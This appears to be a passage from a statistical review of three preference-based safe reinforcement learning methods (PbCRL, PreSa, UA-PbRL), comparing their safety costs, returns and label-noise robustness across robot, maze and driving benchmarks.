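The navigation results are fairly convincing. The gap in cost between PbCRL and the plain model is 8.5 on Goal (standard error about 1.5), 13.3 on Button (standard error 4.4) and 7.0 on Push (standard error 2.9). These standard errors assume that the ± figures Li and colleagues report are standard deviations between runs.

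The gap is much smaller on the walking tasks. It is about 1 on both HalfCheetah and Humanoid, with a standard error of about 1, so five runs cannot establish that the plain model is less safe there. On Walker2d, the plain model meets the budget and gets 6% more return than PbCRL. Even the oracle goes slightly over budget on Goal, Push and Humanoid, so a small overrun is weak evidence against a cost model.

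Li and colleagues also ran all six tasks with a budget of 20. The plain model then exceeded the budget on every walking task, but only by 2% to 13%, compared with 35% on Goal. This pattern fits their explanation that the plain model underestimates costs with a long upper tail. Speed-limit tasks probably have shorter tails because a robot can slow down, but this is a guess, since Li and colleagues did not compare the learned and true cost distributions on the walking tasks.

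With that budget, the oracle's return fell to 1.8 on Push and 2.6 on Button. PbCRL still had a lower cost than the plain model, at 20.7 versus 28.2 on Push and 19.1 versus 25.7 on Button. Li and colleagues conclude that such a tight limit makes the methods indistinguishable, but this is true only of the returns.

PbCRL's safety comes with lower returns than the plain model's on all six tasks. Its returns nearly match the oracle's on Goal and Button, but are 10% to 13% lower on the walking tasks and 33% lower on Push. The Push result is hard to reconcile with the claim that PbCRL's returns on the navigation tasks are comparable to the oracle's.

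RLSF's low costs need careful interpretation. At the end of training on Goal, its cost model estimated the policy's cost at 89.5, when the true cost was 8.2 and the budget was 20. Because the learned cost was far over budget, the multiplier would have kept pushing the policy to be more cautious, even though the true cost was well within budget. The learned costs on Push and Button were also about 80. This version of RLSF had only coarse labels on long segments.

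The plain model shows the opposite error. On Goal, its learned cost was 0.12, very close to its limit of 0, but its true cost was 27.0. On Push, its learned cost was 1.62, slightly above the limit, so some of the excess there may come from training rather than from the cost model.

### What five runs can hide

PbCRL's average costs are taken over five training runs, but a designer would deploy the policy from only one. On Push, the average cost is 34.9, just under the budget of 35, and the standard deviation between runs is 3.1. If costs are roughly normally distributed across runs, about 48% of runs would produce a policy that exceeds the budget. The same calculation gives 33% on Button and 23% on Goal.

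The oracle does no better, at 59% on Push and 64% on Goal. Its Lagrange multiplier pushes the average cost towards the budget rather than safely below it, so many runs will slightly exceed it. A designer who needs each policy to be safe would have to test it before deployment or aim for a lower cost.

### How much the online labels contribute

As noted earlier, PbCRL exceeds the budget on Goal and Push when it gets no labels on its own trajectories. Its return is then higher too:

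| | Return, no online labels | Return, full PbCRL | Cost, no online labels | Cost, full PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (budget 20) | 24.8 | 23.4 | 22.7 | 18.5 |
| Push (budget 35) | 3.8 | 3.2 | 37.5 | 34.9 |

The excess is about seven standard errors on Goal, so it is clearly real there, but only about one on Push. Even without online labels, PbCRL is safer than the plain model on Goal, with a similar return.

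The comparison with the plain model may be unfair. PbCRL pre-trains on trajectories from an agent with access to the true cost, while Li and colleagues describe their baselines as fully online, so PbCRL might do better because of its data. But in the test of different dead-zone widths, a version with no dead zone had a cost of 28.1 on Goal, so pre-training alone was evidently not enough to keep the policy within budget.

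PbCRL also had lower costs than the plain model in the driving tasks. With a budget of 0.1, its cost was 0.07 on a blocked road and 0.08 when changing lanes, while the plain model exceeded the budget on both. However, the distance between learned and true costs cannot explain PbCRL's advantage on the blocked road.

Li and colleagues also tried PbCRL on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. It judged PbCRL's answers less harmful 82.1% of the time and Safe RLHF's 76.5%, but even training on helpfulness alone reached 60.7%. These results are preliminary and include no measure of variation between runs. The learned cost model also scored PbCRL and Safe RLHF almost the same, at −3.03 and −2.97.

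### Learning from recordings

PreSa's problem is harder because it must learn both the task and the safety limit from labels, without a simulator. Gong and colleagues compared it with an adapted Safe RLHF, which fits reward and cost models and then trains a Constrained Decision Transformer on their scores. They also compared it with two methods that use ground-truth information: one imitates only trajectories whose true cost is within budget, and the other trains the same transformer on true rewards and costs.

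Each cell gives normalised reward, then normalised cost. The first three rows are the averages from the main results, which cover 17 of the 38 tasks.

| Tasks | PreSa | Adapted Safe RLHF | Imitating safe trajectories | Transformer, true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym, 10 selected | 0.22 / 0.78 | 0.24 / 1.50 | 0.27 / 0.63 | 0.52 / 1.24 |
| BulletGym, 4 selected | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 1.71 | 0.41 / 0.86 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
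| MetaDrive, 3 selected | 0.27 / 0.44 | 0.39 / 1.28 | 0.20 / 1.20 | 0.34 / 0.60 |
| SafetyGym, all 21 | 0.25 / 1.23 | 0.32 / 1.70 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.54 / 1.06 |
| BulletGym, all 8 | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 1.49 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.68 / 1.04 |
| MetaDrive, all 9 | 0.32 / 0.51 | 0.37 / 1.25 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.42 / 0.80 |

On the selected tasks, PreSa is within budget on average in all three suites, while Safe RLHF is over budget in all three. But PreSa earns less reward than Safe RLHF in each suite, and only about half as much on BulletGym.

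The figure of 0.78 seems to be a mistake, because the ten costs printed above it average 0.89, which would still count as safe. The choice of tasks matters more. Three of the 17 selected tasks have a cost above 1 (CarButton1, CarButton2 and SwimmerVelocity), as do four of the other 21. These shares are similar, but the four failures outside the main table are the worst, with costs from 2.86 to 5.89. Including them raises the SafetyGym average to 1.23, which is above the safe limit of 1.

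Counting tasks is less sensitive to a few very bad results:

| | PreSa | Adapted Safe RLHF | Imitating safe trajectories | Transformer, true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within budget, of 38 | 31 | 12 | 31 | 21 |

By this count, PreSa does far better than Safe RLHF and equals the imitation method. The imitation method has a lower average cost and a higher reward on SafetyGym, but PreSa has a higher reward on MetaDrive. The imitation method requires safety labels for whole trajectories. When Gong and colleagues imitated safe segments instead, the policies met the budget on only 21 tasks. PreSa also has only segment labels, but it does much better with them than simple imitation does.

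Gong and colleagues say PreSa matches or beats offline methods that use true rewards and costs. Against the transformer, this holds only for safety. The transformer exceeds the budget on 17 tasks but earns more reward in every suite.

The transformer is less safe with learned scores than with true ones. Its cost rises from 1.06 to 1.70 on SafetyGym, from 1.04 to 1.49 on BulletGym, and from 0.80 to 1.25 on MetaDrive. This supports the argument for avoiding separate reward and cost models. But even with true scores, the transformer was slightly over budget on SafetyGym and BulletGym, so a safer training algorithm might have made Safe RLHF a stronger baseline.

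### One cost for three budgets

The averages over budgets conceal another weakness. On DroneCircle, PreSa's normalised cost is 0.72, which counts as safe. The results for the separate budgets are:

| Budget | Normalised cost | Approximate true cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.34 | 13 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 11 |
| 40 | 0.29 | 12 |

PreSa's policy has nearly the same cost whichever budget the labels are based on, and it exceeds the strictest budget. This may be because PreSa trains on almost the same dataset each time. Raising the budget from 10 to 40 increases the number of segments labelled safe only from 4,625 to 5,739 out of 20,000.

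### Wrong labels

Gong and colleagues randomly flipped some labels on four BulletGym tasks. With 10% of the safety labels wrong, PreSa stayed within budget on all four. With 30% wrong, its cost rose from 0.09 to 1.49 on BallRun and from 0.72 to 1.41 on DroneCircle. Flipping preference labels did less harm to safety. With 30% flipped, PreSa still stayed within budget on every task, although its reward on DroneCircle fell from 0.54 to 0.18.

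The PreSa paper concludes that PreSa consistently outperforms the baselines when labels are noisy. But on DroneRun, with 10% or 20% of the safety labels wrong, one baseline had both a higher reward and a lower cost than PreSa. This baseline gives a segment a positive label only if the segment is both safe and preferred, then trains on these labels with PreSa's safety loss.

Even more surprisingly, the same baseline's cost on BallRun fell from 4.79 with perfect labels to 0.04 with 10% of the safety labels wrong. Flipping labels also changes the balance between positive and negative examples, which may matter more to the baseline than whether the labels are correct.

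### Driving with human labels

A program supplied the labels in all the tests above, but in the driving study by Gong and colleagues, people supplied the labels and judged the results. CPL received one overall preference for each pair, covering both progress and safety.

| | PreSa | CPL with general preferences | Adapted Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection: safe drives | 87% | 80% | 70% |
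| U-turn: safe drives | 83% | 73% | 55% |
| Average: safe drives | 85% | 77% | 63% |
| Task completion relative to PreSa | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

PreSa ranked first for safety and progress on both tasks. This is encouraging because people provided the training labels and judged the results. It also suggests that improving safety doesn't always reduce reward.

The comparison used only 60 drives per method, with ten from each of three training runs on each of two tasks. If the drives were independent, the 22-point lead over Safe RLHF would have a standard error of about 8 points, so it is probably not due to chance. The 8-point lead over CPL would have a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Drives from the same trained policy are likely to be similar, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

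Only the comparison with CPL bears on whether to ask about safety separately. Its result is uncertain, and PreSa also had more information, because it got two safety labels for each pair in addition to the preference that CPL got. CPL might have caught up if it had been given more pairs.

Even the best method drove unsafely in about one drive in seven. That rate would be unacceptable on a real road.

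### Time spent in the noisy region

UA-PbRL has no safety limit, so Xu and colleagues count the steps it takes in the noisy region. Each robot result is an average over four training runs. Returns are negative because the reward falls with distance from the target.

| Method | Ant: steps in region | Ant: mean return | Swimmer: steps in region | Swimmer: mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard preference learning | 58.4 | −1,815 | 332.9 | −2,822 |
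| The same, with a distributional critic | 68.5 | −1,583 | 316.7 | −2,698 |
| CPL | 46.1 | −1,819 | 293.8 | −2,498 |
| Reward ensemble, risk-averse policy | 51.2 | −1,677 | 220.1 | −2,791 |
| UA-PbRL, uniform prior | 44.4 | −2,061 | 252.4 | −2,711 |
| UA-PbRL, risk-neutral policy | 53.2 | −1,768 | 230.8 | −2,575 |
| UA-PbRL | 21.8 | −1,896 | 113.6 | −2,913 |

UA-PbRL spent about a third as long in the region as standard preference learning on both tasks. It spent roughly half as long there as the reward ensemble, which also trains a risk-averse policy, so risk aversion alone doesn't explain its advantage.

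It had the best average return in the worst 10% of episodes on both tasks, but the lowest mean return on Swimmer. The difference from standard preference learning there was well within the variation between runs. CPL's mean return was about 400 higher, a little over two standard errors.

The ablations show that UA-PbRL needs both its learned prior and its risk-averse policy. On Ant, the full method reduces time in the region by 36.6 steps relative to standard preference learning. The reduction is 14.0 steps with a uniform prior and 5.2 with a risk-neutral policy. The reward model's uncertainty estimates help little if the policy ignores them, and a risk-averse policy is less effective without them.

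Xu and colleagues write that a risk-aware agent should avoid Ant's noisy region completely. In the worst 10% of episodes, the UA-PbRL agent still spent an average of 124.5 steps there, compared with 218.5 for standard preference learning.

The maze results vary much more between runs. The table gives the average number of steps in the noisy region and the standard deviation.

| | Maze 1 | Maze 2 | Maze 3 |
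|---|---|---|---|
| Standard preference learning | 272.7 ± 20.2 | 121.2 ± 5.9 | 71.1 ± 71.7 |
| Reward ensemble, risk-averse policy | 172.3 ± 19.7 | 98.0 ± 16.1 | 53.7 ± 47.0 |
| UA-PbRL | 86.1 ± 86.4 | 5.2 ± 7.3 | 27.7 ± 33.1 |

UA-PbRL clearly succeeded in maze 2, where it almost never entered the region and its mean return of 65.4 was nearly the same as the ensemble's 65.8. In maze 3, the differences are no larger than expected from chance.

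In maze 1, the standard deviation of UA-PbRL's steps in the noisy region is as large as the mean. These figures would result if two runs avoided the region entirely and two spent 172 steps there, which is the ensemble's average. The actual runs may have differed, but a designer who trained UA-PbRL once could not count on getting a policy that avoids the region. CPL had the highest mean return in this maze, 47.6 against 32.6 for UA-PbRL, but spent 310.5 steps in the noisy region.

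### Why the results do not form one ranking

The three sets of experiments differ in what the agent knows, what it may do during training and what counts as a violation:

| | PbCRL | PreSa | UA-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | true | learned from preferences | learned from preferences |
| Practice in a simulator | yes | no | no |
| Safety limit | on average learned cost | on classification of labelled segments | none |
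| Violation score | cost per episode | cost divided by budget | steps in the marked region |
| Training runs | 5 | 3 for each budget | 4 |

The costs would be hard to compare even in the same units. PbCRL's costs divided by their budgets average 0.95, compared with PreSa's 0.81 on BulletGym, but the lower figure does not make PreSa safer. PbCRL is trained to use up its budget because a higher cost usually allows a higher reward. Once a policy is within budget, a still lower cost may only mean that it does very little. On MetaDrive, for example, the baseline with combined labels had a normalised cost of 0.09 and a reward of zero.

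Even on tasks with the same name, the results don't show whether PbCRL or PreSa is safer, because the two were tested under different conditions. PbCRL's normalised cost is much lower on HalfCheetah (0.93 against 4.11) but higher on Walker2d (0.92 against 0). PbCRL had the true reward, could practise in the environment and faced a budget of 5, while PreSa had only recorded data and faced budgets of 20, 40 and 80.

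The baselines also differ between papers. Li and colleagues adapt Safe RLHF by giving it the true reward and training it in a simulator, while Gong and colleagues make it learn the reward and train from recordings. A method that beats one version may not beat the other.

The direction of the differences within each set is easier to compare. PbCRL had a lower cost than the plain Bradley–Terry model on all six tasks, PreSa had a lower average cost than Safe RLHF in all three suites, and UA-PbRL spent less time in the noisy region than standard preference learning on all five tasks. PbCRL and PreSa also earned less reward than their baselines throughout the simulated benchmarks.

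UA-PbRL had a lower mean return than standard preference learning on the two robot tasks but a slightly higher one in all three mazes. The noise in these tasks can reduce the reward, so an agent may gain by avoiding the noise. Obeying a speed limit brings no such gain, because the robot's reward rises with its speed.

Some of the comparisons show how close a method comes to what is possible with full information. PbCRL comes close to its oracle on Goal and Button but not on Push. PreSa matches the safety record of imitating truly safe trajectories but earns less reward on two of the three suites. Xu and colleagues include no agent trained on the true reward in their robot and maze comparisons, so it is unknown how far UA-PbRL is from the best achievable policy.

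Rare failures are even harder to compare. Xu and colleagues report results for the worst 10% of episodes, but the main results for PbCRL and PreSa give only average costs, so the size of these two methods' worst failures is unknown.
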